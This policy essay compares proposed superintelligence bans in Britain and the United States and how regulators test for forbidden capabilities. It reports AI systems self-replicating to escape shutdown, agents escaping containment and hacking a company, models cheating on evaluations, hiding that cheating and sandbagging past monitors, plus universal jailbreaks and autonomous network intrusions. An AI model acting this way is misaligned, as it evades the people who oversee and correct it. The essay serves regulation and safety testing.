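A person commits the crime intentionally by engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development. Facilitation includes automated AI research and activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill. So the prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant wanted a superintelligence, or had even thought about one.

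Suppose a security company trains an agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that they can repair the weak points. The same agent could break into networks without permission. If the company sets out to make the agent much better at breaking in, its engineers are deliberately facilitating superintelligence on a literal reading of the draft. The draft expressly excludes defences based on the work's benefits, a voluntary safety code or the work being part of research for another purpose. A court might look for a narrower reading, but little in the text supports one.

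Recklessness has two elements. First, there must have been a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development. Second, the person must have either failed to give due consideration to that risk or gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

The first element would normally be very hard to prove, because experts disagree about which work leads to superintelligence. The draft removes most of this difficulty by having the court presume that the risk was substantial if the activities resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or are materially connected with one.

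Suppose a company with no interest in hacking trains a general programming assistant, and its testers find that the new model can break into twice as many practice networks as the old one. If that is a material improvement, the prosecutor no longer has to explain how a programming assistant might lead to a system that defeats the state. The company can still argue that it acted reasonably. But if it skipped a required precaution, and the omission is materially connected with the risk, that establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

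The court must also consider how foreseeable the risk was, whether the company ignored warnings or test results, and what extra precautions it took. It must disregard precautions meant to manage the dangers of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development. Heavy spending on containing a future superintelligence, or on aligning its goals with human ones, would therefore not help a company's defence. This follows from ControlAI's view that nobody should build superintelligence, but it also weakens one legal incentive for safety work.

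The wording needs repair in at least three places:

- The clause on skipped precautions allows for evidence to the contrary, but the presumption of substantial risk has no such words. A court could take this to mean that a defendant may not rebut it.
- The draft explains when an improvement is "material", but only for the purposes of the section on precautions. An improvement is material there if a qualified evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill. The offences that carry a life sentence refer instead to the section that lists the skills, which contains no explanation of the word.
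- The penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one that sets out the home secretary's duty to review the assessment.

Parliament could fix all of this in an afternoon. A defence lawyer would be quick to exploit the errors if it didn't.

### What British offenders would face

An individual who develops, deploys or operates a superintelligence could go to prison for life. The maximum fine for a company is £18 million or 10% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court may add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of £10 billion could therefore be fined up to £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million for each further day. The court must also order the company to forfeit the relevant model weights, training data, code and hardware, and must normally have them destroyed. Automated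 AI research carries the same penalties.

Liability would extend beyond the executives. Anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offence would count as having committed it. To avoid liability, an employee would have to show that they had no intention of taking part in such activities, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who had some doubts about a project but kept working on it would struggle to show that they could not reasonably have known. At sentencing, the judge would take each offender's role and degree of control into account. Ministers would also have six months to set up protections for whistleblowers and a scheme under which people can report accidental results without fear of prosecution.

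Inspectors could enter business premises, examine records and test AI systems, and could forbid the developer from watching or recording the tests. The home secretary could suspend an activity that was likely to break the law and could contribute to a superintelligence. In an emergency, the home secretary could also give orders to a developer that had broken no law, if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level of a precursor skill. These orders would last up to six months and could be renewed.

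These powers and offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, so the development ban would not cover a company that trained its model wholly in California. The draft therefore requires the government to seek a worldwide agreement with the same content, to help convene a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year, and to rehearse its response to a superintelligence every six months.

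### A comparison with human minds

US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between those dates.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published with their announcement, defines artificial superintelligence as any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more loosely describes a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence" and on systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting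 shutdown commands". Under the summary, however, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of that ability, which suggests that a developer could repair such a system and keep it.

The bill as introduced covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026), also uses "exceeds". The earlier summary said "match or exceed", and required only a broad range of domains rather than most of them. Both changes narrow the ban. A system that only matched people at law, medicine and programming could have been illegal under the summary but is not under the later wording. Similarly, a system that outperformed people in thirty fields out of a hundred might have been covered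 by the summary but would not be covered by the bill.

Neither wording specifies which humans a model must outperform. The Future of Life Institute's preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* at least refers to "all humans". A model can easily beat the average adult at tax law but lose to a tax lawyer, or beat most tax lawyers but lose to the best one. A ban that compares models with the average adult may already apply to several on the market, while one that compares them with the best specialist in each field would apply much later.

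The phrase about easy modification also matters, though neither Stan nor the Associated Press mentions it in the later version. Without it, a developer could stay within the law by leaving out a small last step, such as giving a model access to tools it is already capable of using.

A system can also qualify in a second way, whatever its scores on cognitive tasks. In the summary of 3 September, this alternative covered systems capable of taking power away from humanity, and it counted "overthrowing or undermining" the American government as doing so. "Undermining" was the weakest word in the summary, since a successful disinformation campaign might undermine a government while leaving humans in charge. By the time the bill was introduced, the test was whether a system could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This test is similar to the British definition but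 harder to meet, because a system could cripple a country's police without disempowering humanity.

The American bill also covers precursors. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign. The two reports imply very different laws. If the characteristics are grounds for a ban, a system could be illegal without being anywhere near superintelligent, whereas if they are warning signs, the regulator would use them to decide which systems to examine.

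Another part of the bill covers AI systems based on an input, the amount of computation used to train them. It would immediately pause work on advanced AI systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reported that the company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

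Individuals who violate or evade the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison. The summary also provides for the forced dissolution of companies, which it calls a "corporate death penalty", and the supervised destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The prison terms are shorter than under the British draft, but dissolution is a harsher penalty for a company than the draft's fine of 10% of turnover. As under the British draft, the government would have to pursue an international ban. The sponsors also want to use export controls to stop superintelligence abroad.

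### A definition without a ban

The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Its definition of superintelligence has three conditions, and a system must meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
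- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The second condition in S. 2938 combines "match or exceed" from the early Sanders–Casar summary with "most" from the later text. But a system must also meet the other two conditions, so S. 2938 would exclude a highly intelligent system that only answers questions, while either version of the Sanders–Casar cognitive test could include it.

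Building a superintelligence would not in itself break this law. The bill uses its definition of superintelligence in an evaluation programme that the Department of Energy would have to launch within 90 days. Developers of advanced systems, which the bill defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, would have to take part and hand over information about training and model architecture on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

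The department would run standardised and classified tests, including deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, and develop methods for containing dangerous systems. According to Congress Docket, it would also help Congress assess the risk of superintelligence and propose forms of government oversight. Officials would have to consider nationalisation as one option. Legisletter's *S. 2938* notes that the bill counts "scheming behavior", such as deceiving operators or hiding abilities, as an adverse incident. The energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for a permanent framework, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

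A vague definition does much less damage here than in a criminal ban, because officials who misjudge whether a system is close to superintelligence may write a poor report but won't send anyone to prison. The obligations that carry a penalty depend on the amount of training compute, which a company can calculate.

### Putting one model through the definitions

OpenAI's Astra models, among the strongest of late 2026, show how much these definitions differ. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid body in ten tasks. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did best but succeeded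 in only 61 of 100 episodes. This example assumes that one model achieved both results.

Under the Sanders–Casar summary of 3 September, this model is probably a superintelligence. It matches experts in a very difficult field, and a prosecutor could easily add programming, translation and a dozen school subjects, which together look like a broad range. The robot result is a weak defence, because a system can be clumsy and still cover a broad range of tasks.

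Under the wording of 23 September, two honest juries could easily disagree. The prosecutor would have to show that the model exceeds human performance, but experts given a day might also solve nearly all the physics problems. The model is far faster and cheaper, though it is unclear from the reported definition whether speed and cost count. The two sides could also dispute what "most domains or tasks" means. A list of university subjects would favour the prosecution, while a list of everything people do at work would include nursing, plumbing and cooking, and so favour the defence. The defence would cite the 61 robot episodes, and the prosecution would answer that moving a body isn't cognitive performance.

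The answer is clearer under S. 2938, where these results don't make the model a superintelligence. The physics result supports only the condition about human performance. Ten set tasks in a simulator provide little evidence that the model can operate for long in open-ended environments, and neither test measures its ability to modify itself. Its developer would still have to join the evaluation programme if training had used enough compute.

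Both results are nearly irrelevant to the British draft, under which an inspector would want to know about hacking. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) provides a more useful example, recounting how over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. This is good evidence that the agents had the precursor skill of hacking, although breaking into one company is far easier than overcoming the armed forces. The physics model would thus be legal to run in Britain, but its developer's staff could face prosecution if the company trained a successor there that was materially better at hacking.

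| Definition | What makes a system superintelligent | Verdict on the model, from these two results |
|---|---|---|
| UK draft bill | It can seriously damage national security by overcoming the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Not superintelligent |
| UK kill-switch amendment | It can, on its own, compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability | Not superintelligent |
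| Sanders–Casar, 3 September | It matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks | Probably superintelligent |
| Sanders–Casar, 23 September | It exceeds humans in most domains or tasks | Depends on the list of domains and on whom it is compared with |
| Sanders–Casar, alternative test | It can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Not superintelligent |
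| S. 2938 | It works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds humans in most domains, and may modify itself to get around control | Not shown |

The definitions differ in what they test as well as in how high they set the bar. An adaptive program that could shut down every police and army network in Britain but do nothing else would be a superintelligence under the British draft, yet it would fail every test that compares it with human minds. A system that outdid the best scientists in every field but ran on an isolated computer and only answered questions would clearly meet the Sanders–Casar cognitive test. Whether it met the British test would depend on whether the "system" includes the isolation, a problem that also arises with a ban on models capable of copying themselves.

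Legislators who worry about loss of control have good reason to prefer the British approach, because it identifies the danger directly. The American comparison with humans is easier to test, at least in part, because researchers already have thousands of exams and benchmarks, but it measures something that may not be dangerous in itself.

### Too broad

Opponents of the American bill argue that it would ban existing AI. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the sponsors' own account shows that systems already in use have the traits the bill would forbid. This argument has considerable merit. In their announcement, Sanders and Casar described how OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by themselves, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. Axios adds that the models tried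 to hide their cheating. If the capacity to deceive humans is enough to make a system illegal, the sponsors' account is evidence that these models would be banned. The other precursors could be just as broad. The Beijing scientists required that a system "substantially" increase someone's ability to design a weapon, but Roll Call reports no such qualification in the bill.

Casar answered that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. This is a fair reply to the worry that the bill would outlaw AI in general, since the pause applies only above 10^25 operations. But it doesn't help developers of large general-purpose models, the systems critics have in mind. The sponsors could also reply that they intend to cover today's most advanced models. Sanders said it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced when their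 leaders admit they are losing control. On that view, the disagreement is about whether present systems are too dangerous, which redrafting the bill can't settle.

Changing "broad range" to "most" removed part of the problem. The sponsors could remove more of it by stating that a precursor triggers an investigation, not a ban. Some people who share the sponsors' worries also want a more limited law. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for confronting superintelligence but called for "a more measured approach".

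ControlAI anticipated this objection in its British draft and included two safeguards. The burden of the precautions must be proportionate to the risk that a developer's work will improve a precursor skill, and ministers must explain why the rules go no further than the threat requires. But these safeguards apply only to the regulations on precautions, not to the offence of deliberately improving a precursor skill, which the security company in the earlier example would risk committing.

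### Too vague for criminal law

People should be able to find out whether an act is a crime before they do it. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, and the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to define offences clearly. The phrases "most domains or tasks" and "material improvement" are weak by this standard, especially when offenders could face 20 years or life in prison.

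Criminal law does use flexible standards. British courts decide whether driving was dangerous by comparing it with what they would expect of a competent and careful driver. ControlAI similarly asks what a reasonable developer would have done, or what a qualified evaluator would consider a meaningful increase. But nearly everyone has some experience of careful driving, whereas evaluators have no settled view of how much better at hacking a model must be before the difference is meaningful. A 5% rise on one test might mean nothing, or it might mean that a model can now take control of a network it previously couldn't enter.

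Under the draft, ministers may prescribe tests and thresholds to clarify whether an improvement is material. A result above or below a threshold would be evidence, but not conclusive, so a company that stayed below it could still face prosecution. ControlAI probably wanted to stop developers from training models to score just under a limit. That worry is sensible, but the rule means that honest developers never get a firm answer about whether an improvement is material.

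Sanders and Casar rely more on prior approval. Companies that must submit their plans for approval can ask the department questions before they spend money or break the law. Casar defended mandatory rules by saying that letting companies act on their own risk tolerance is not how "any other industry" works. This is a good argument for licensing, but drug companies and aircraft makers also know roughly what their regulators will measure. A licence to develop a model can't establish in advance whether the finished system will exceed humans in most domains.

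### Too late

The definitions based on overthrowing a state or disempowering humanity have a more basic weakness. The only conclusive proof that a system can do these things is that it has done them, and by then there may be no court to hear the case. Punishing an ordinary crime after the event still deters others, but a ban on superintelligence has to prevent the first violation.

Both sets of drafters therefore try to act earlier. In Britain the home secretary could halt an activity before an offence, and in the United States the pause would stop the largest training runs while officials wrote the rules. The recklessness offence also punishes people for running a risk, whether or not a superintelligence results. These measures are reasonable, but they shift most of the practical work from superintelligence to its precursors. If a dangerous system developed through an unlisted ability, the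 British rules on skills would not cover it until ministers added that ability and Parliament approved.

Even the presumption of risk takes effect late, because it depends on an improvement that has already happened. A company often can't tell how good a model will be at hacking until it has trained and tested it. By then the weights exist, and an employee could copy them or an outsider could steal them. The self-reporting scheme gives the company a reason to report the result at this point rather than hide it. But the company can report only what its testers find, and a half-hearted test might show no improvement in a model that a determined attacker could use to break into a bank's computer systems.

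## Testing for a forbidden capability

To find out whether a model has a forbidden capability, testers have to turn the wording of the ban into tasks that the model either completes or fails. The Beijing line on cyberattacks covers systems that can, on their own, carry out attacks causing serious financial losses. A tester would have to take five steps to apply it:

1. State the harm. The tester decides what counts as a serious loss, for example a medium-sized manufacturer that has to stop production for a week.
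2. Break the harm into tasks. An attacker would have to get into the network, reach the machines that matter, avoid the people watching for intruders and then do the damage.
3. Build the tasks. Nobody can let a model attack a real manufacturer, so engineers build a simulated network, known as a cyber range.
4. Choose the help the model gets. This includes its tools, time, budget and starting access, and whether the developer's safeguards are on.
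5. Set a pass mark. The tester decides how many successes, out of how many attempts, count as having the capability.

The help a model gets can change its score a great deal. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes spending two weeks on one model's scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. The model's success rate on a set of practice hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, although the model had not changed. Testers call this kind of work elicitation, and a low score may mean only that they did too little of it. In 2026 AISI also reported that raising the usual limits on how much computing a model can use during a test changes how capable it appears.

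Testing with the safeguards switched off makes sense if the red line forbids a capability, because safeguards can be bypassed, though it may look unfair to the developer. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. One took an expert ten minutes to find, while another, on a model released six months later, took more than seven hours.

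The pass mark matters just as much. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model has the capability if the pass mark is one success, but not if it is success in most attempts. One success is the more sensible standard for an attacker who can keep trying, because at a 30% success rate, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

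Testers also have to check whether a model passed by cheating, because a raw score can be too high as well as too low. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026.

Most pass marks are the capability thresholds in companies' own safety policies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that sixteen developers signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 and that companies have published such policies since. IDAIS set no pass marks for its five red lines, so anyone who tests a model against them has to choose their own.

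### Two verdicts on replication

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in December 2024 that AI had already crossed the red line of self-replication. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, two open-weight models that anyone can download. They put each model in a scaffold, started it in a folder containing its own code and weights, and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if it produced a separate, working copy that did not depend on the original. Llama succeeded in five of its ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten, and neither ever refused.

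The team also got a system to copy itself when someone tried to shut it down. The researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and told the system to replicate first. The test is evidence that a person could set up such a model to do this, but not that the model was trying to survive.

A larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), followed in March 2025. It gave 32 systems ten trials each, and 11 systems copied themselves at least once. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Success rates rose from 10% at that size to 70% at 123 billion parameters. This time the researchers also reported cases in which a system working on an unrelated task detected that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to.

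AISI's RepliBench, also from 2025, splits replication into component skills. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy there and keeping it running. In some tasks, a model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require or buy computing power from a cloud company. On the 11 groups for which AISI tracked results, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, and warned that its tasks were simpler than those conditions.

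The two teams reached different conclusions mainly because their tests started at different stages. At Fudan, the model already had its weights and a machine powerful enough to run a second copy, while RepliBench also tests whether a model can obtain them. The teams also scored differently. Pan and colleagues counted complete replications, so one success was enough to show the capability, whereas AISI measured separate skills and set no threshold for counting a model as able to replicate. A model can average well on separate skills and still have a poor chance of completing the whole sequence. For example, a model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

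The Fudan result has a stronger claim to meeting the literal wording of the Beijing line. The researchers ordered the copying and provided the machine, so a developer could argue that the model had human approval and assistance, but the model could have taken the same steps without an order. AISI's test is closer to the danger behind the line, which is a system that spreads where nobody can switch it off. The Fudan team was right about the wording, but its result mainly shows that the wording covers a fairly ordinary computer administration task.

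The newest result partly fills the gap between the two tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into a second computer and then copy a model onto it. Palisade Research gave each agent a single instruction and no further help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 29 of 36 runs (81%), while Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, did so in 2 of 36. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the small open-weight Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 33% of runs.

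In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on one rented machine and left it alone. It broke into a second machine and copied itself there. That copy did the same to a third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to a fourth. The four machines were on three continents, and the sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Every target had one fairly easy security flaw and no defences. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, which is right for measuring capability but not for predicting what a model will do. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all runs. The researchers also had the Claude and GPT models copy a Qwen model instead of themselves, because their own weights sit on their developers' servers. The Beijing line also covers creating new systems, but only those "of similar or greater abilities", and Claude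 Opus 4.6 was installing a weaker model than itself. On a strict reading, the 33% for the small Qwen model is better evidence of crossing the line than the 81% for Claude.

| Test | What the model started with | What it had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Its own files and a machine able to run two copies | Start a working copy on the same machine | 5 of 10 and 9 of 10 trials |
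| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Its own files and a target device within reach | Log in, transfer the files and start a working copy | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once |
| RepliBench, 2025 | Varies by task | Separate skills, such as buying computing power | Over 60% for the two best models, on 11 of 20 groups of tasks |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | A model's files and a network with a weak target | Break in, transfer the files and start a working copy | 81% for the best model, excluding refusals |

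The Palisade experiment also shows a weakness in testing skills separately. RepliBench includes tasks in which a model earns money, passes identity checks and rents a server, but a model that can break into someone else's server may not need to do any of these. Testers who split a harm into steps have to guess which steps a model would take, and a model that fails several of them can still cause the harm another way.

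Developers have given replication less weight in their policies. Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases.

### A cyberattack without a victim

The best evidence on the cyberattack red line comes from a test that AISI published on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest cyber range without human help. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Engineers had deliberately left a weak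 route into earlier ranges, but not into this one. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find a way through by itself.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

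*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of the conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. It was small, with no cloud services or real users. An error in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so although they had no passwords, they effectively started with a foothold.

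The lack of internet access also held the models back, and a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved their results. AISI itself described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The models clearly acted autonomously, since AISI gave them only an objective. Whether their attack would result in "serious financial losses" is less clear. Their objective was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, which they proved by recovering one credential. They didn't have to steal, lock or destroy anything, and the company was fictional, so the test couldn't measure actual losses. Thesis9 points out that nobody was defending the network, so the test also couldn't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

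A regulator could reasonably infer that the Astra models can complete the missing step against some victims. An intruder who controls a company's research systems can usually copy the research or lock the staff out, and this tends to be easier than getting in. So with safeguards off, the models very probably have the forbidden capability against a company that relies on automated protection and has nobody monitoring its systems. AISI's test doesn't show whether they have it against a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

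Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from another test of the model, on challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge will be for a model. A regulator that set a pass mark for "hard" challenges would therefore have to specify which ones it meant.

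OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is a better basis for a test than the Beijing wording, because testers can observe an attack but would have to estimate the losses it would cause. A model meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal, or if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. The threshold still doesn't include a success rate or define "hardened". AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet it.

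To test the Beijing line itself, AISI would need a range that contains a working business, with orders, payroll, backups and people trying to stop the attack. Testers could then estimate the cost of the damage. AISI's more modest next version of the range will test models that start outside the network separately from models that start with a foothold inside it, so that the setup error no longer affects the result.

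### How much novices gain

The Beijing line on weapons forbids substantial uplift, which testers can measure in a controlled trial. AISI ran one on planning a difficult biology laboratory procedure. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with a group who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

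Whether 4.7 is "substantial" depends on how often people succeed without the model. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the same ratio can stand for very different gains:

| Success with the internet alone | Success with 4.7 times the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 |

A regulator who drew the line at a gain of ten percentage points would allow the model in the first case and forbid it in the other two. Koessler and colleagues' advice to state increases in absolute terms therefore affects which models are allowed. But for a very severe harm, even a gain of 3.5 points might be too much.

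Building a weapon also requires someone to carry out a feasible plan, and practical skill may be what a novice lacks most. AISI reported that in its internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI gave no effect size, and the link with heavier use is weak evidence that the model helped, since the keenest participants may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully.

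Tests of the model alone are cheaper, but they measure what the model knows rather than how much it helps a novice. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts, who averaged 44%. A novice may not know which question to ask, or may fail to recognise a wrong answer, so the gain for the novice could be much smaller. No responsible tester can run the most direct trial, in which volunteers try to make a weapon. Researchers have to use safer procedures that need similar skills, and then judge how far the results apply to weapons.

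### No pass mark for power seeking or deception

The red line on power-seeking forbids conduct, so testers have to see what a model does when nobody has asked it to gain power. They usually give it an ordinary job in a setting where extra access or resources would help, and watch whether it takes them, which models often do. Air and colleagues cite one experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

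This was not obviously "undue", since an engineer who started another copy of an overloaded service would be doing the job well. In the first Fudan study, systems that got stuck stopped other programs or restarted the computer. One of them shut down its own model by mistake, which suggests that these actions were not a grab for control, even though they resemble one. Testers can settle some of these cases by giving the model explicit limits in advance, because exceeding a known limit cannot be excused as doing the job well.

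AISI has tested for conduct that is easier to condemn because few people would call it ordinary competence. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. AISI's finding is a comparison between models, so a regulator would still have to decide what rate of attacks is too high.

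Neither a limit of zero nor a low nonzero limit on forbidden behavior works well. If the limit is zero, the result depends on how long the testers keep going, because almost any model may do something forbidden in enough runs. If the limit is one run in a thousand, a model that does a million jobs a day could comply and still cause a thousand incidents daily. The measured rate also depends on which situations the testers invent. A scenario with many chances to gain power will produce more power seeking than a week of routine office work, and nobody has agreed on a standard mix of scenarios.

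Deception poses a more basic difficulty for testing. The Beijing line forbids systems that can "consistently" mislead their designers or regulators about the other lines, but a model that successfully misleads its testers looks harmless to them. A test can therefore catch models that fail to mislead the testers on that occasion while passing the ones the line forbids.

Researchers get around this by telling a model to hide an ability they know it has, then seeing whether a second team or an automated monitor notices. This deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models, including open-weight models several generations behind the frontier, can sandbag subtly when told to. Its researchers tried to detect sandbagging by monitoring what the models wrote and by looking for signs of deception in their internal activity. Examining internal activity worked well for small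 models, but both methods became less accurate with a larger model and a more complex task. Monitoring in particular did not reliably distinguish sandbagging from honest mistakes.

As of 2025, AISI had found no model sandbagging on its own initiative in its tests. That is reassuring about propensity, but the deception red line concerns capability. If hiding an ability on instruction is enough to cross the line, some fairly old models have crossed it. If "consistently" means fooling every detection method over many tests, nobody knows how to show that a model can or can't do this. A test that finds no deception is becoming even harder to interpret as more models identify their situation as a possible test.

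### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

The fullest attempt to attach tests to lines like these is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, wrote with Concordia AI. For each danger, it sets a red line at the intolerable outcome and a yellow line as an early warning that a model is getting close. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone.

The idea of the yellow line appeared in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) and is nearly the same as the early-warning thresholds that IDAIS had adopted in Venice a few months earlier. Testers can set a yellow line at a level that a model can reach safely in a laboratory, so they can learn that a model has crossed it without waiting for a real pandemic or bank failure.

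In July 2025, the laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers seven areas of risk. No model had crossed a red line in any of them. Every model was below the yellow line for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, but most were above it for persuasion and manipulation because they were effective at changing people's minds. Persuasion isn't among the five Beijing lines, so a regulator who tested only for those would have missed the area where the laboratory found the most models in the yellow zone.

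Four months earlier, the Fudan researchers had reported that 11 systems could already replicate themselves, and they described self-replication as one of the principal red lines. Two research groups in the same city thus gave the public opposite answers about whether AI had crossed a red line. They could both be right about their experiments, because they defined the line differently. The Fudan team treated the ability itself as the line, while the laboratory placed a warning zone before its red line, so a model could have a worrying ability without reaching the intolerable level.

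*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update released in February, made the replication test more demanding. It defines replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision, so a second copy on the same machine would no longer count. In the earlier experiment, an agent had to keep a service available under a changing load and could do so by enlarging what was already running. In the new one, an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service to free resources, which gives the agent a job-related reason to create copies, though nobody tells it to.

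This design could also help with power seeking. The laboratory is especially concerned about agents that disregard resource quotas or instructions not to spread. Testers can count how often an agent exceeds a quota. That count wouldn't capture everything the Beijing scientists meant by "unduly", but two testers would get the same result.

The cyber result shows how quickly such findings go out of date. In July 2025 no model the laboratory tested had reached even the warning level for cyberattacks. Less than 17 months later, the Astra models were breaking into a network that AISI had expected to resist them for much longer. The two organisations used different tests and different models, so the results don't give a precise rate of progress. But a regulator who certified models once a year could easily have found no warning at one inspection and a crossed line at the next.

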